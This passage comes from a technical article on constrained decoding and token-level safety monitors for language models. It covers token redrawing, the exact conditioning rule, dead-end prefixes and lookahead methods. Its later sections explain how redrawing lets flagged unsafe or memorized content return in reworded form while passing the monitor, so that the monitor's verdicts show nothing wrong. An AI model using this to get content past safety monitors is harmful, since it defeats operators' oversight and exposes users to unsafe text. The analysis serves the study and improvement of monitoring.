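The second and third rows have the same pass rate, but the distortion is about three times as large when the forbidden strings share the opening AA, because AAB then receives the probability of both forbidden strings. The last row has the lowest pass rate and no distortion. An operator therefore cannot determine the distortion from the pass rate, although the pass rate does limit it in some respects.

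The divergence in the other direction, KL(P*‖q), is never more than log(1/G), because ∏α(x)/G is never more than 1/G. Ye and colleagues prove that for any pass rate, some model and constraint produce a divergence of this order, so the limit is about as tight as a general one can be. KL(q‖P*) has no limit that depends on G alone. In the two-letter example, making B ever rarer after A raises KL(q‖P*) indefinitely while G stays close to 1/2. KL(q‖P*) is more sensitive than KL(P*‖q) to outputs that are common under redrawing but very rare under P*.

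Top-p sampling is milder because it sets a minimum on the accepted mass at each position. At a setting of 0.9, each position adds at most log(1/0.9), or about 0.105, to the sum. Gareev and colleagues prove that the corresponding limit for whole texts, in both directions, is the maximum length times the log of one over the smallest share kept. A safety monitor does not guarantee a minimum share, and in the modified example the single position after the A adds 9.2.

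*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (Reddy, Walker and colleagues, 2026) calls the first term of the identity, E_q[Σ log(1/αₜ)], the "projection tax" and shows that it equals KL(q‖P), the divergence from the base model. Any distribution that always passes must diverge from the base model by at least log(1/G), so that part of the tax would remain even if the system sampled P* perfectly. In the two-letter example, the tax is 0.347 nats, of which 0.288 are unavoidable and only 0.059 are due to redrawing. When only AAA and BAA pass, the tax is 2.6 nats, all of it unavoidable.

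The distinction affects how to interpret Reddy and colleagues' example. A model must solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 and give its answer inside a JSON object. It answers 27 instead of 14. The accepted mass is close to zero at the first tokens, because the model puts most of its probability on beginning with ordinary prose rather than a brace. But every passing answer has the same opening punctuation, so those small factors are equal and cancel. Only the punctuation after the answer could make q differ from P*. Restarting until the model writes valid JSON would probably produce much the same mistake, since the model would still answer without first working the problem out.

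Their remedy is to have the model write an unrestricted draft first and then produce the JSON with the draft in its context. On a set of school mathematics problems, this raised a 1-billion-parameter model's share of answers that were both correct and correctly formatted from 15.24% to 39.0%. The draft changes the prompt, and with it P and P*, so the improvement does not conflict with Nguyen and colleagues' inequality, which compares a system with and without a mask on the same prompt. Similarly, a high projection tax for a safety monitor shows that the base model would often write what the monitor forbids, but it doesn't show how far redrawing is from P*.

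### Redrawing larger pieces

A system can also redraw a larger chunk, such as a sentence or a fixed number of tokens. The formula for q stays the same, except that each α is the total probability of the acceptable chunks at that point, and there are fewer factors. If one chunk covers the whole answer, the only factor is G and the method becomes restarting, which is exact. In the two-letter example, a chunk of two letters gives each passing text probability 1/3.

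Redrawing in chunks can save much of the computation that redrawing single tokens saves. In the earlier example of a 1,000-token answer, where each token has a 1% chance of triggering a rejection, restarting took about 23,000 drafts on average. If the system instead writes twenty chunks of 50 tokens and redraws only the rejected chunks, each chunk needs about 1.65 attempts on average, and the whole answer takes about 1,650 tokens.

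Larger chunks usually bring q closer to P*, but not always. Suppose texts have three letters, each equally likely to be A or B, and the monitor rejects any text that begins with AA, or that begins with B and ends in A. If the system redraws one letter at a time, every passing text has exactly one position where the monitor rejects half the probability, so q equals P* and half the texts begin with B. If the system redraws the first two letters together, AB, BA and BB are equally likely, so two thirds of the texts begin with B. Rejecting AA now lowers the share of texts that begin with A, but rejecting a final A still doesn't lower the share that begin with B.

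The formula also requires that the text itself determine where each chunk ends. *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses two rules that both satisfy this requirement. A chunk ends when the model becomes uncertain about the next token, which tends to happen where a new unit of meaning begins, or when the chunk reaches a maximum length, such as 32 tokens.

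### Monitors that accept at random

Cascade Reward Sampling sometimes keeps a chunk of text that scores below its threshold. A second model scores the text including the new chunk. If the score r reaches the threshold τ, the system keeps the chunk. If not, the system keeps it with probability exp((r − τ)/β), where β sets the tolerance. When a chunk scores 0.5 below the threshold, the system keeps it 37% of the time if β is 0.5 and 0.7% of the time if β is 0.1. As β approaches zero, the rule becomes a strict cutoff at τ.

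When acceptance is random, the filter accepts each token with a probability a(token) between zero and one instead of giving a yes or no. Redrawing then produces a token with probability p(token) × a(token)/α, where α is now the sum of p × a over all tokens. For a whole answer, q(x) is P(x) times the product of its tokens' acceptance probabilities, divided by ∏α(x). The natural target is the distribution produced by restarting whenever a draft fails any of its random checks. Redrawing matches this target exactly when, as before, ∏α(x) is the same for every output that can survive.

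When the monitor's verdicts are random, excluding rejected tokens produces a different distribution from redrawing, because a token that fails once might pass the next time. Suppose tokens X and Y each have probability 0.5, and the monitor always accepts X and accepts Y half the time. Redrawing from both gives X two thirds of the time, but excluding Y after a rejection gives X 75% of the time. The same problem can arise unintentionally when the monitor is a language model that samples its verdict. Storing and reusing the first verdict for each token does not help, because it has the same effect as excluding rejected tokens.

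The order in which the system tries tokens also affects the distribution, even with a strict monitor. *Token-level Accept or Reject* (2025) describes a method that tests candidate tokens from most to least probable. A system that tests tokens in this order and takes the first accepted one always chooses the most probable acceptable token. In the opening example, it would write b every time, while redrawing writes c a third of the time.

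### A limit on the number of draws

A real system must limit how many times it redraws. If it tries at most K tokens at a position, the monitor rejects all of them with probability (1 − α)ᴷ, where α is the accepted mass. For K = 10, this probability is 0.1% when α is 0.5 and 35% when α is 0.1. The limit therefore matters most where the base model puts most of its probability on tokens the monitor rejects.

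The system could refuse when it reaches the limit. The table applies this policy to the address example.

| Draws allowed per position | "Sorry" answer | "Sure" answer | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.050 | 0.450 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.095 | 0.405 |
| 5 | 0.500 | 0.205 | 0.295 |
| 20 | 0.500 | 0.439 | 0.061 |
| No limit | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |

A limit of one draw per position is the stop-and-refuse policy, whose finished answers follow P*, and having no limit is ordinary redrawing. Between these, raising the limit reduces refusals but increases distortion. A limit of K can multiply the probability of an answer by at most K at each position, whereas unlimited redrawing multiplies it by 1/α. In the two-letter example with the probability of 0.0001, a limit of five draws keeps AB to about 0.05% of finished texts, but nearly half of all requests end in a refusal. The limit works only if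 rejected tokens can be drawn again, because if they were excluded, the system would reach B on its second draw.

Published methods more often keep generating when every candidate fails. In *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026), the monitor predicts how likely the finished text is to be safe and rejects tokens that score below a threshold. If all K candidates fail, the system writes the one with the highest score. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) does the same with fixed-size blocks. If no block passes, this amounts to drawing a fixed number of blocks and keeping the best.

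If the system falls back on the best of several rejected candidates, it can deliver texts that P* never produces, so KL(q‖P*) becomes infinite and delivered text is no longer guaranteed to have passed the monitor. *Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?* (2026) adds a limit on rejections per text to a method that redraws reasoning steps. Once the system reaches the limit, it accepts every later step. A safety filter with such a limit would reach it soonest on the prompts that trigger the most rejections, and the rest of the answer would then come straight from the base model.

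## The exact per-token rule and dead-end prefixes

In the two-letter example, redrawing made AB too common because it didn't account for how likely each first letter was to lead to a passing text. A per-token rule that accounts for this probability samples P*.

### The rule

The pass probability h of a prefix is the probability that the base model, continuing freely from that prefix, produces a passing output. Before the first token, h equals the overall pass rate G. The pass probability is 0 for any prefix the monitor has flagged and 1 for a finished passing output.

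P* is the base model conditioned on passing, so its next-token probabilities are the base model's, conditioned on the same event. Bayes' rule gives

P*(token | prefix) = p(token | prefix) × h(prefix + token) / h(prefix).

The rule weights each token by h(prefix + token), the probability that the text will pass if the model writes that token. Dividing by h(prefix) makes the probabilities sum to one, because h(prefix) is the average of h(prefix + token) over the base model's choice of next token. Multiplying these probabilities over a whole answer cancels the h in each numerator with the h in the next denominator. For a passing answer, this leaves P(x)/G, which is P*(x).

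Mathematicians call this rule Doob's h-transform. *Twist, Don't Tilt* (2026) credits it to Doob (1957) and applies it to diffusion language models, which fill in masked positions over several steps.

In the two-letter example, where only AA fails, the rule changes the first letter as follows.

| First letter | p | h | Exact rule | Redrawing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| B | 1/2 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/2 |

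Under the rule, B always follows A. After a B, the two letters remain equally likely, so AB, BA and BB each get 1/3, as they should. If the model's own probability of B after A is 0.0001, h(A) falls to 0.0001 and the rule starts only about one text in 10,000 with A. In the address example, "Sure" has an h of 0.1, and the rule gives it a probability of 0.5 × 0.1/0.55, or 0.091. Restarting gives the same probability, but the exact rule discards no drafts.

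### How a yes-or-no filter differs

Redrawing follows the same formula with a cruder h, which is 0 for a token the monitor rejects and 1 for every other token. The denominator is then the accepted mass α. This amounts to assuming that any text the monitor has not yet flagged is certain to pass. *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Kung and colleagues, 2024) describes the same relation. Its method estimates h, and it becomes ordinary masking if every non-zero estimate is set to 1.

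The substitution is sometimes harmless. *Attention Meets Reachability* (Alpay and Senturk, 2026) proves that masking matches conditioning at a position exactly when h is the same for every allowed token. The shared value can be low. In the three-letter model where only AAA and BAA pass, h is 1/9 for both A and B as first letters, so redrawing is exact.

When h differs among the allowed tokens, Alpay and Senturk bound the error that redrawing introduces at a single position. If Γ is the largest h among the allowed tokens divided by the smallest, the KL divergence of the redrawing distribution from the exact rule's distribution is at most log Γ.

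The proof is short. For each allowed token, the ratio of its probability under redrawing to its probability under the exact rule is the average h of the allowed tokens divided by the token's own h. Taking logs and averaging gives

KL = log(average of h) − average of (log h),

where both averages weight the allowed tokens as redrawing does. The first term is at most the log of the largest h, and the second average is at least the log of the smallest, so the difference is at most log Γ.

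In Alpay and Senturk's example, the filter accepts only the outputs "a" and "ba". The model starts with "a" 60% of the time and "b" 40% of the time. The probability h that the finished output passes is 0.1 after "a" and 0.01 after "b". Masking leaves "b" at 40%, while conditioning on passing reduces it to 6.25%. The larger h is 10 times the smaller, so the divergence between the two distributions can be at most ln 10, or about 2.30 nats. The actual divergence is 0.47 nats.

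The bound is very loose when the spread is small. If no allowed token is more than twice as likely to pass as another, the divergence at that position can't exceed about 0.06 nats, while the bound is log 2, or about 0.69. So moderate differences in h cause little error at any single position, and the serious errors come from positions where h differs by orders of magnitude. If one allowed token has an h of zero, Γ is infinite and the bound doesn't limit the divergence at all. A grammar checker can exclude such tokens, but a safety monitor generally can't identify them.

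### Dead-end prefixes

A dead-end prefix is a partial text that the monitor has accepted but that has little or no chance of reaching a passing ending. For example, in *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*, Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) prompted a model with "The Fed says" and masked any token that would make a word longer than five letters. One output was "the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg", followed by an ellipsis.

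Every word up to "fixed" is short enough, and "mortg" has exactly five letters, so the filter allows them all. But the model would nearly always continue "mortg" with "age", which the filter rejects. The next token must then be punctuation, a space or another low-probability continuation that obeys the rule but makes little sense. In another output, the model wrote "inflation" as "infl- ation".

An improbable token can lead to more rejections, because the model must then continue a text it would rarely have generated. It may return to the blocked idea, trigger the filter again, and repeat this until it reaches the length limit.

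The exact rule acts earlier, making "mortg" much less likely because few continuations from there pass the filter. It also makes "fixed" somewhat less likely, since "fixed" often leads to "mortgage" in a sentence about 30-year loans. When Lew and colleagues approximated the conditioned distribution instead of masking, the model wrote about the Fed buying "$100B in debt per month".

A low accepted mass α reveals a dead end, because h can never exceed the accepted mass at the next position. But α can be close to one while h is close to zero if the rejections come several tokens later. In that case, α falls only after the word that caused the problem is already in the text.

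"Mortg" is a nearly dead end, because a full stop after it would satisfy the rule. In a true dead end, h is exactly zero. In the JSON example from Dang and colleagues, a model keeps opening braces, and the text reaches a true dead end once too few tokens remain to close them all. If each closing brace takes one token, a text with 60 open braces and 59 tokens left can't pass. Truncation can also turn a nearly dead end into a true one. If the only acceptable next token has a probability of 0.0001, top-p sampling at 0.9 removes it from the base model's distribution, so redrawing can't produce an acceptable token.

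Under the exact rule, generation never reaches a dead end. It still reaches prefixes that are unlikely to pass the filter, in proportion to their chance of passing. This is correct because P* contains the rare outputs that begin with these prefixes, and a system that avoided all such prefixes would never produce those outputs.

### Removing true dead ends

For a fixed format, a program can rule out true dead ends without estimating any probabilities. Dang and colleagues allow a token only if some valid completion fits into the remaining length. They tested this on function calls, the structured requests a model sends to other software. Even when the system developed four drafts in parallel, ordinary masking produced the correct format in only 95.3% of cases for JSON and 98.1% for a Python-like syntax, while the length-aware mask did so every time. Compared with unconstrained generation, the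 length-aware mask was 10% slower and ordinary masking was 8% slower.

*Breaking the Space Barrier and its Application to Language Model Inference* (2026) proves that a mask of this kind is the least restrictive one that works, because if it allowed any further token, some model would produce an invalid output. A program can also calculate in advance whether any valid output fits the limit. *Structural Automata for Neural Semantic Parsing* (2026) also guarantees valid output, by always keeping one complete, checked ending in reserve. The system departs from that ending only when the model ranks another token higher and the system has already found a valid ending that follows that token. If the search misses a valid ending, the system may reject a token the model ranked higher, but the output is still valid.

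These methods guarantee validity but do not sample P*. On the formats tested in *Breaking the Space Barrier and its Application to Language Model Inference*, the mask had no effect until the last 17 to 38 tokens. Until then, the text has the same distribution as under ordinary masking, so it can still reach prefixes that are nearly dead ends. This can make the writing worse, as Zhang and colleagues show. They asked for a sentence ending in "in the park". A program called guidance, which checks only whether the requirement can still be met, produced a fragment ending "an heavily secured.in the park". Their method, which estimates h, produced "A man and a woman are walking in the park".

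### Why h is hard to compute

Like G, h is a sum over too many texts to add up one by one. Some constraints allow a shortcut, but Pachet and Roy (2026) prove in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* that no general shortcut exists unless a large class of problems that computer scientists believe to be hard is easy.

Their proof builds a language model around a logical formula with m true-or-false variables. The model first writes m random bits, which assign a value to each variable. If the assignment makes the formula true, the model ends the text. Otherwise it writes one more symbol and then ends. Each next-token probability is easy to compute, because checking one assignment is easy. A text passes the filter only if it ends immediately after the m bits. The pass probability h at the start is then the number of assignments that make the formula true, divided by 2ᵐ. Computing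 h exactly would therefore give the number of solutions to the formula. Counting these solutions is #P-hard, and nobody knows a fast general method for it.

In the same construction, h is zero at the start exactly when the formula has no solution, so even telling a dead end from a live prefix can be as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary logical formula has a solution.

These are worst-case results, and ordinary text may be easier. One can also estimate h by generating continuations and counting how many pass, which works well when h is large. Estimating an h of 0.5 with a typical error of 10% of its value takes about 100 continuations, but an h of 0.0001 takes about a million. The exact rule needs an estimate for every plausible next token at every position, and the small values matter most because they mark the dead ends.

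### When h can be computed

According to Pachet and Roy, whether the calculation is feasible depends on how much information about the prefix must be kept. It becomes feasible if a small, fixed set of states can summarize everything about the prefix that affects the rest of the text. Such a summary must exist for both the constraint and the model.

For the constraint, the summary can be a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that changes state as it reads tokens. It accepts a text if it finishes in one of the states designated as accepting. Zhang and colleagues use three states to check that the phrase "gets cold" appears somewhere. The automaton is in the first state when no part of the phrase has just appeared, the second when the last word was "gets", and the third once the whole phrase has appeared. Swapping the accepting and non-accepting states gives an automaton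 that forbids the phrase.

A large language model has no small summary of this kind, since its next-token probabilities can depend on every earlier token. Zhang and colleagues therefore approximate it with a hidden Markov model, a much simpler text generator, trained on texts sampled from the language model. At each step, the hidden Markov model moves to one of a fixed number of hidden states, with probabilities that depend only on its current state, and then generates a token with probabilities that depend only on the new state.

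If two prefixes leave both the automaton and the hidden Markov model in the same states, with the same number of tokens left, they have the same chance of passing. A program can therefore fill in a table of pass probabilities, working backward from the end. With no tokens left, the entry is 1 if the automaton is in an accepting state and 0 otherwise. With r tokens left, the entry for hidden state z and automaton state s is

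hᵣ(z, s) = Σ T(z′ | z) × E(w | z′) × hᵣ₋₁(z′, s′),

where T is the probability of moving to hidden state z′, E is the probability of writing token w there, and s′ is the automaton's state after it reads w. The sum covers every z′ and w.

In an example from Dang and colleagues that is small enough to work by hand, a model writes three random bits, and a text passes if it contains exactly one 1. Random bits need only one hidden state, so the table depends only on the number of 1s so far.

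| Bits left | No 1 yet | One 1 | Two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.375 | – | – |

Each entry is the average of two entries in the row above, one for writing a 0 next and one for writing a 1. The last row gives the overall pass rate, 3/8. Under the exact rule, the first token is a 1 with probability 0.5 × 0.25/0.375 = 1/3, and 100, 010 and 001 are equally likely. With a mask that removes every true dead end, the first token is still a 1 half the time.

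For real text, the program fills in the table once, before generation begins. This takes computation proportional to the product of the text's length, the number of transitions in the automaton and the square of the number of hidden states. During generation, the program tracks the probability of each hidden state given the prefix and uses these probabilities as weights to average the table entries. It multiplies the resulting estimate of h for each token by the language model's probability for that token, then rescales the products so that they sum to 1.

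The output always satisfies the constraint, because the estimate is zero for any token that leaves no valid ending. But how close its distribution is to P* depends on how well the hidden Markov model estimates the true h. Alpay and Senturk's proof also applies to estimates, and shows that the divergence at a position is at most the log of the spread, across tokens, in the ratio of true to estimated h. An estimate that is ten times too high for every token therefore doesn't change the distribution at that position.

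Finite automata can't track unlimited nesting, such as brackets within brackets. If the text length is limited, an automaton can represent every possible arrangement of open brackets, but the number of arrangements grows exponentially with depth. In *Tractable Hierarchical Control of Autoregressive Language Models*, Scribner, Vergari and Belle (2026) use an automaton with a stack, which records what is still open, and show that the calculation then takes polynomial time. Their results matched brute-force calculation exactly on random hidden Markov models with two hidden states and texts of up to ten tokens. They have not yet combined the method with a large language model, whose tokens often don't match a grammar's symbols.

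### Results with language models

Dang and colleagues tested this kind of lookahead with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on function calls, and also on writing SQL queries. They used sequential Monte Carlo, which develops several drafts in parallel and corrects their proportions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The function-call results are for the largest hidden Markov model tested.

| Drafts | Function calls, masking | Function calls, lookahead | SQL, masking | SQL, lookahead |
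|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.4 | 66.5 | 59.8 | 56.2 |
| 4 | 69.3 | 70.5 | 65.4 | 67.9 |
| 8 | 69.7 | 71.5 | 67.2 | 69.1 |

With one draft there are no proportions to correct, so the first row shows the effect of the per-token probabilities alone. In that row, lookahead made no real difference to function calls and lowered accuracy on SQL. With eight drafts, lookahead helped on both tasks, but on SQL the mask that only removes true dead ends reached 69.0%, almost the same as lookahead.

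This is an imperfect test of the exact rule. Dang and colleagues blended the language model's probabilities with those of the constrained hidden Markov model in a proportion they tuned, instead of multiplying by h. For SQL, the ordinary type of automaton ran out of memory, so they used a type that can accept the same text along several paths, and their calculation counted such a text once per path. Accuracy also measures closeness to P* only indirectly, since P* can itself contain wrong answers.

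Lookahead made generation 3.1 to 10.2 times slower than with no constraint, depending on the number of hidden states. Sampling two million texts to train the hidden Markov model took about two hours on one H100 graphics processor, and training took up to three more. This preparation is done only once for each language model, since a new constraint needs only a new automaton.

Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations*, identify a weakness in the imitation. They gave an ordinary hidden Markov model a sentence about firing someone "after just one" and changed the person from a coach to an employee. The model's predictions for the next word barely changed, although "season" should be much more likely when the person is a coach.

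In their remedy, a small network reads the language model's internal representation of the prefix and predicts the hidden state of a hidden Markov model, which then calculates what may follow. The backward table doesn't depend on the prefix, so the program still computes it only once. The remedy reduced perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by 10–15% over whole continuations and by 60% for the next token. When GPT-2 had to write a sentence containing several given words, both the old and new versions always used the words, but the new version's sentences were closer to human ones, scoring 0.321 on BLEU-4 against 0.290.

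Yidou-Weng and colleagues prove that, even with the network, the information passing from the prefix to the predicted continuation is at most the base-2 log of the number of hidden states. Dang and colleagues' largest model has 16,384 states, so its limit is 14 bits. This may be enough to record the topic and grammar of a sentence, but probably not which of many earlier details would make the next sentence dangerous.

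### Whether a safety monitor fits this form

Part of a typical safety policy can be written as a finite automaton, which can recognize a list of banned phrases, a particular street address or anything formatted like a credit card number. The Qwen monitor's rule that two consecutive tokens must look unsafe is also a small automaton, but the neural network that decides whether each token looks unsafe is not.

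Ahmed, Belem and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models*, explain that a neural monitor adds a second difficulty beyond the language model's own. Even if a simple generator produced the text, the program would still need a compact description of which texts the monitor accepts. They cite a proof that producing such a description is NP-hard even for a single artificial neuron, so no efficient general method is known. They also know of no general way to update a neural monitor's verdict after each new token from only that token and the previous verdict.

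One answer is to use a simpler monitor. In *TRACE Back from the Future*, Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck (2025) give every token in the vocabulary a weight between 0 and 1 and multiply the weights to estimate the probability that a text is acceptable. The backward calculation can use these products directly. They learn the weights from texts that a stronger classifier has scored, and the method adds about 10% to generation time.

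Yidou-Weng and colleagues used the same kind of classifier to make GPT-2 less toxic. Average toxicity, as scored by an outside service, fell from 0.254 to 0.015, and generation took 14% longer. An ordinary hidden Markov model had already reached 0.016, so nearly all of the improvement came from looking ahead with token weights rather than from reading the prefix better.

Toxicity is a favourable case because single words often reveal it, whereas instructions for making a weapon can consist entirely of ordinary words. A product of token weights also ignores word order, so it gives the same score to "never take bleach, call a doctor" and "never call a doctor, take bleach". No weight exceeds 1, so later text can never raise the score, even if it corrects or explains what came before. If an operator replaced a neural monitor with token weights, the system could come close to its conditioned distribution,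 but that distribution would be conditioned on a much weaker monitor.

Ahmed and colleagues keep the neural monitor and approximate its behaviour instead. For each likely next token, their method generates one complete continuation and runs the monitor on it. The method then uses the monitor's gradient, which shows how small changes to the text would change the score, to estimate the average score of similar continuations. In their tests of toxicity, sentiment and topic, more than 95% of outputs met the requirement. But the estimate describes only texts close to the sampled continuation. The method can underestimate h if that continuation is harmful and the passing ones are very different, and it can overestimate h if the sample is a rare harmless one. Other methods train a classifier to predict h directly from the prefix, which avoids generating continuations but doesn't guarantee that the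 prediction is right.

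## Why filtered content can return in other words

A system that sampled exactly from P* by applying the exact per-token rule could still give users unsafe text, because P* includes every unsafe output that the monitor misses. Token redrawing also makes many of those outputs more common than they are in P*.

### Misses in the conditioned model

Let u be the share of the base model's outputs that are unsafe, m the share of unsafe outputs that the monitor accepts, and f the share of safe outputs that it flags. Unsafe outputs that pass have a total probability of um, and safe outputs that pass have (1 − u)(1 − f). The two add up to the overall pass rate G, so the unsafe share of passing outputs is

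um / [um + (1 − u)(1 − f)].

The same result is simpler when written as odds. Before filtering, the odds of an unsafe output are u to 1 − u. Conditioning multiplies these odds by m/(1 − f), regardless of the value of u.

The answers that Mishra and colleagues collected give realistic values. In their test set of 6,998 answers, 3.56% were harmful. For each classifier, they report recall (the share of harmful answers it flagged, which equals 1 − m) and precision (the share of flagged answers that were harmful). f can be calculated from these figures. The table applies the formula to two open safety classifiers, one of them before and after extra training on answers from the same collection.

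| Monitor | Miss rate m | False-alarm rate f | Unsafe share of passing outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 3.56% |
| Llama Guard 3, as released | 55.4% | 7.8% | 2.17% |
| WildGuard, as released | 26.5% | 2.7% | 1.00% |
| Llama Guard 3, after extra training | 12.4% | 1.1% | 0.46% |

The best monitor reduces the unsafe share almost eightfold, although a quarter of the answers it flags are harmless. Both figures are calculated from test scores on complete answers, because Mishra and colleagues did not run any classifier as a live filter. The figures also depend on what counts as harmful. Two people labelled the same 1,050 answers, and one marked 161 as harmful while the other marked 103.

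Many monitors come with only an F1 score, which combines precision and recall and isn't enough to calculate m. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives its largest token-level monitor an F1 score of 77.0 out of 100 on the responses in one English benchmark, counting controversial text as unsafe. A monitor with that score could have any miss rate from zero to about 37%. To calculate the unsafe share, an operator therefore needs the two error rates separately, as well as u.

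The value of u varies widely between prompts. With the best monitor in the table, conditioning multiplies the odds of an unsafe output by about 0.125. If the base model answers a prompt unsafely half the time, 11% of the passing outputs are unsafe. If it does so 90% of the time, 53% are. A monitor with fixed error rates therefore leaves the largest unsafe share on the prompts that the base model most often answers unsafely.

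### When every draft is unsafe

In the extreme case, a prompt makes the base model produce unsafe text every time, and the monitor misses 1% of it. P* then contains only unsafe text that the monitor missed. A system that restarts until a draft passes will always deliver unsafe text, after 100 drafts on average. A system that stops at the first flag delivers unsafe text only 1% of the time and refuses otherwise.

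With a limit of N drafts, the chance of delivering an unsafe output is

um × [1 − (1 − G)ᴺ]/G.

For this prompt, the chance is 3.0% with three drafts, 9.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. The limit on drafts hardly matters for ordinary traffic. If every prompt had the average values for the best monitor above, going from one draft to unlimited drafts would raise the chance from 0.44% to 0.46%. A low limit therefore prevents most of the damage on the worst prompts and has little downside on most others.

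The restarting system samples exactly from P*, yet every sample here is unsafe, so exact sampling does not guarantee safety. The stopping policy also follows P* in the answers it finishes, and it is safer only because it finishes so few.

### What token redrawing adds

Suppose a prompt leads the base model to open with unsafe content 20% of the time. After such an opening, the monitor flags 95% of the wordings, weighted by probability, and misses the other 5%, which are just as unsafe. Answers with a safe opening always pass.

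| Policy | Safe answer | Unsafe answer | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 0.800 | 0.200 | 0 |
| Stop and refuse | 0.800 | 0.010 | 0.190 |
| Restart until a draft passes (P*) | 0.988 | 0.012 | 0 |
| Redraw the rejected token | 0.800 | 0.200 | 0 |

The unsafe share under P* is 0.01/0.81, or about 1.2%. With redrawing, it is 20%, the same as without a monitor, because a draft that has begun unsafe content keeps all its probability, and each rejection moves that probability to wordings that pass. Since the monitor approves every delivered answer, an operator who measured safety by the monitor's verdicts on those answers would count none as unsafe.

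By the formula for q, redrawing makes the unsafe answers G/∏α = 0.81/0.05 = 16.2 times as likely as they are under P*. The share of unsafe answers rises by 18.8 percentage points, close to the limit of 1 − G, or 19 points.

In the example, every continuation that passes after an unsafe opening is unsafe. In the address example, the only continuation that passed was a harmless question, so redrawing produced no unsafe answers. Most prompts probably fall between these cases. Suppose that, after the unsafe opening, the monitor still flags 95% of continuations, but the 5% that pass consist of 1% that are unsafe and 4% in which the model turns to something harmless, such as a warning. Redrawing then delivers an unsafe answer 4% of the time, against 0.25% under P*. This is still an increase by a factor of 16.2, but both rates are lower than in the first example because the monitor misses fewer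 unsafe continuations.

Once the monitor has ruled out the most likely wordings, the outcome depends on how the base model divides its remaining probability between rewording the content and retreating from it. Some kinds of text leave more room for rewording than others. *Decoding-Level Taboo* (2026) describes a test that blocks a model's most likely choices whenever it is about to start a new word. Models could use synonyms and roundabout descriptions in ordinary prose, but code broke down immediately because a keyword such as "return" has no substitute. By the same reasoning, a monitor that rejects particular words should have more trouble blocking an idea than a string that has only one correct form.

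### Near-copies of memorized text

The clearest early evidence comes from filters against copying. In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022), Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues built a filter that uses token redrawing. At each step, the filter removes any token that would complete a ten-token sequence on a list of common sequences from the training data, and the model picks another. They preferred this to restarting because a model that assigns very high probability to a memorized passage will keep producing it, leaving the system with no output.

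They tested the filter on GPT-Neo models with up to 6 billion parameters, giving each model 50 tokens of a training text and letting it write the next 50. The filter blocked every sequence on its list and made the continuations much less similar to the originals. But some were still close copies that differed only by a spelling error, different punctuation or spacing, or "&" in place of "and".

Filtered content can return partly because one changed token breaks every ten-token sequence that contains it, so the model can copy the next nine tokens without triggering the filter. The text before the change also remains in place and still makes the memorized passage the most likely continuation. In 0.16% of cases, the filter made the continuation noticeably more similar to the original.

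The models in this test always took the most probable token available, so the results don't give probabilities under random sampling. Ippolito and colleagues also caution that their similarity score can overcount or undercount what a person would call a copy. Still, the filter blocked everything that met its definition. Near-copies passed because that definition covered only exact sequences, not the same content in other words.

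### The banned-letter experiment

Melcer and colleagues compared redrawing with other samplers on a similar problem. They asked Mistral-7B-Instruct to write without a particular vowel. Their 25 prompts paired each of the five vowels with each of five tasks: write a story, describe elephants, explain how to tie a tie, critique the Mona Lisa and summarize the history of artificial intelligence.

Four samplers each generated one answer of up to 200 tokens for every prompt. One was the model without a filter, and another was token redrawing, which the paper calls constrained generation. The third, ASAp, restarts from the beginning after a violation and removes the failed text from the set of possible outputs, which preserves P*. The fourth, AprAD, is the paper's own method, which deletes part of the text and tries again. If a sampler ran the model 2,000 times without finishing, the text it had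 at that point was kept.

Four AI researchers who had not otherwise worked on the evaluation rated the 100 answers, 25 each, without knowing which sampler had produced them. They scored each answer's quality from 1 to 5, regardless of whether it followed the rule. They also scored how well it respected the rule's intent, from 1 for a violation to 3 for compliance. Dropping letters, adding needless accents, using lookalike characters or switching to a foreign language counted against an answer. Any answer that contained the banned letter automatically received a 1 for intent.

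| Sampler | Quality (1–5) | Intent (1–3) | Model runs per delivered token |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 4.68 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Token redrawing | 3.56 | 2.32 | 1.0 |
| ASAp | 1.72 | 2.36 | 321 |
| AprAD | 4.52 | 2.84 | 4.2 |

Without a filter, every answer contained the letter that the prompt had banned. Token redrawing removed the letter but often left the word recognizable. In instructions for tying a tie, the model wrote "unches" when it could not use the letter I and "anchered" when it could not use O. In a history of artificial intelligence written without A, it wrote "computionl modeles" and replaced some Latin letters with Cyrillic ones that look the same.

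Like "mortg" in the earlier example, these misspellings come from prefixes whose likely continuations are almost all blocked by the filter. AprAD can go back and choose a different word. In its instructions for a tie, written without the letter I, the model used "neckwear" instead of "tie".

ASAp's low scores are weak evidence about the quality of P*, the conditioned model. ASAp rarely produced more than a few words before reaching the limit, so nobody saw what 200 tokens from P* would look like on these prompts. One answer was, in full, "To create", and some raters treated such fragments as violations of the rule's intent.

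The rating exercise covered only 25 answers per sampler, and each answer had one rater, so agreement between raters can't be checked. Assuming the answers are independent, AprAD and token redrawing differ by about 2.3 standard errors for quality and 2.5 for intent. Chance alone would seldom produce gaps that large, but their exact size is uncertain.

The experiment fairly directly supports the claim that when a safety filter rejects a token, redrawing can preserve what the model was already writing and change only its form. It doesn't measure how often unsafe content returns. The letter filter checked only for a character, whereas a monitor that judges meaning might flag a misspelled word as readily as the correct one.

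In AprAD's test, a good answer keeps the meaning and expresses it in acceptable words. If the meaning were dangerous, the same fluent rewording would be a safety failure, so AprAD's high score for intent is not evidence that it would remove unsafe content.

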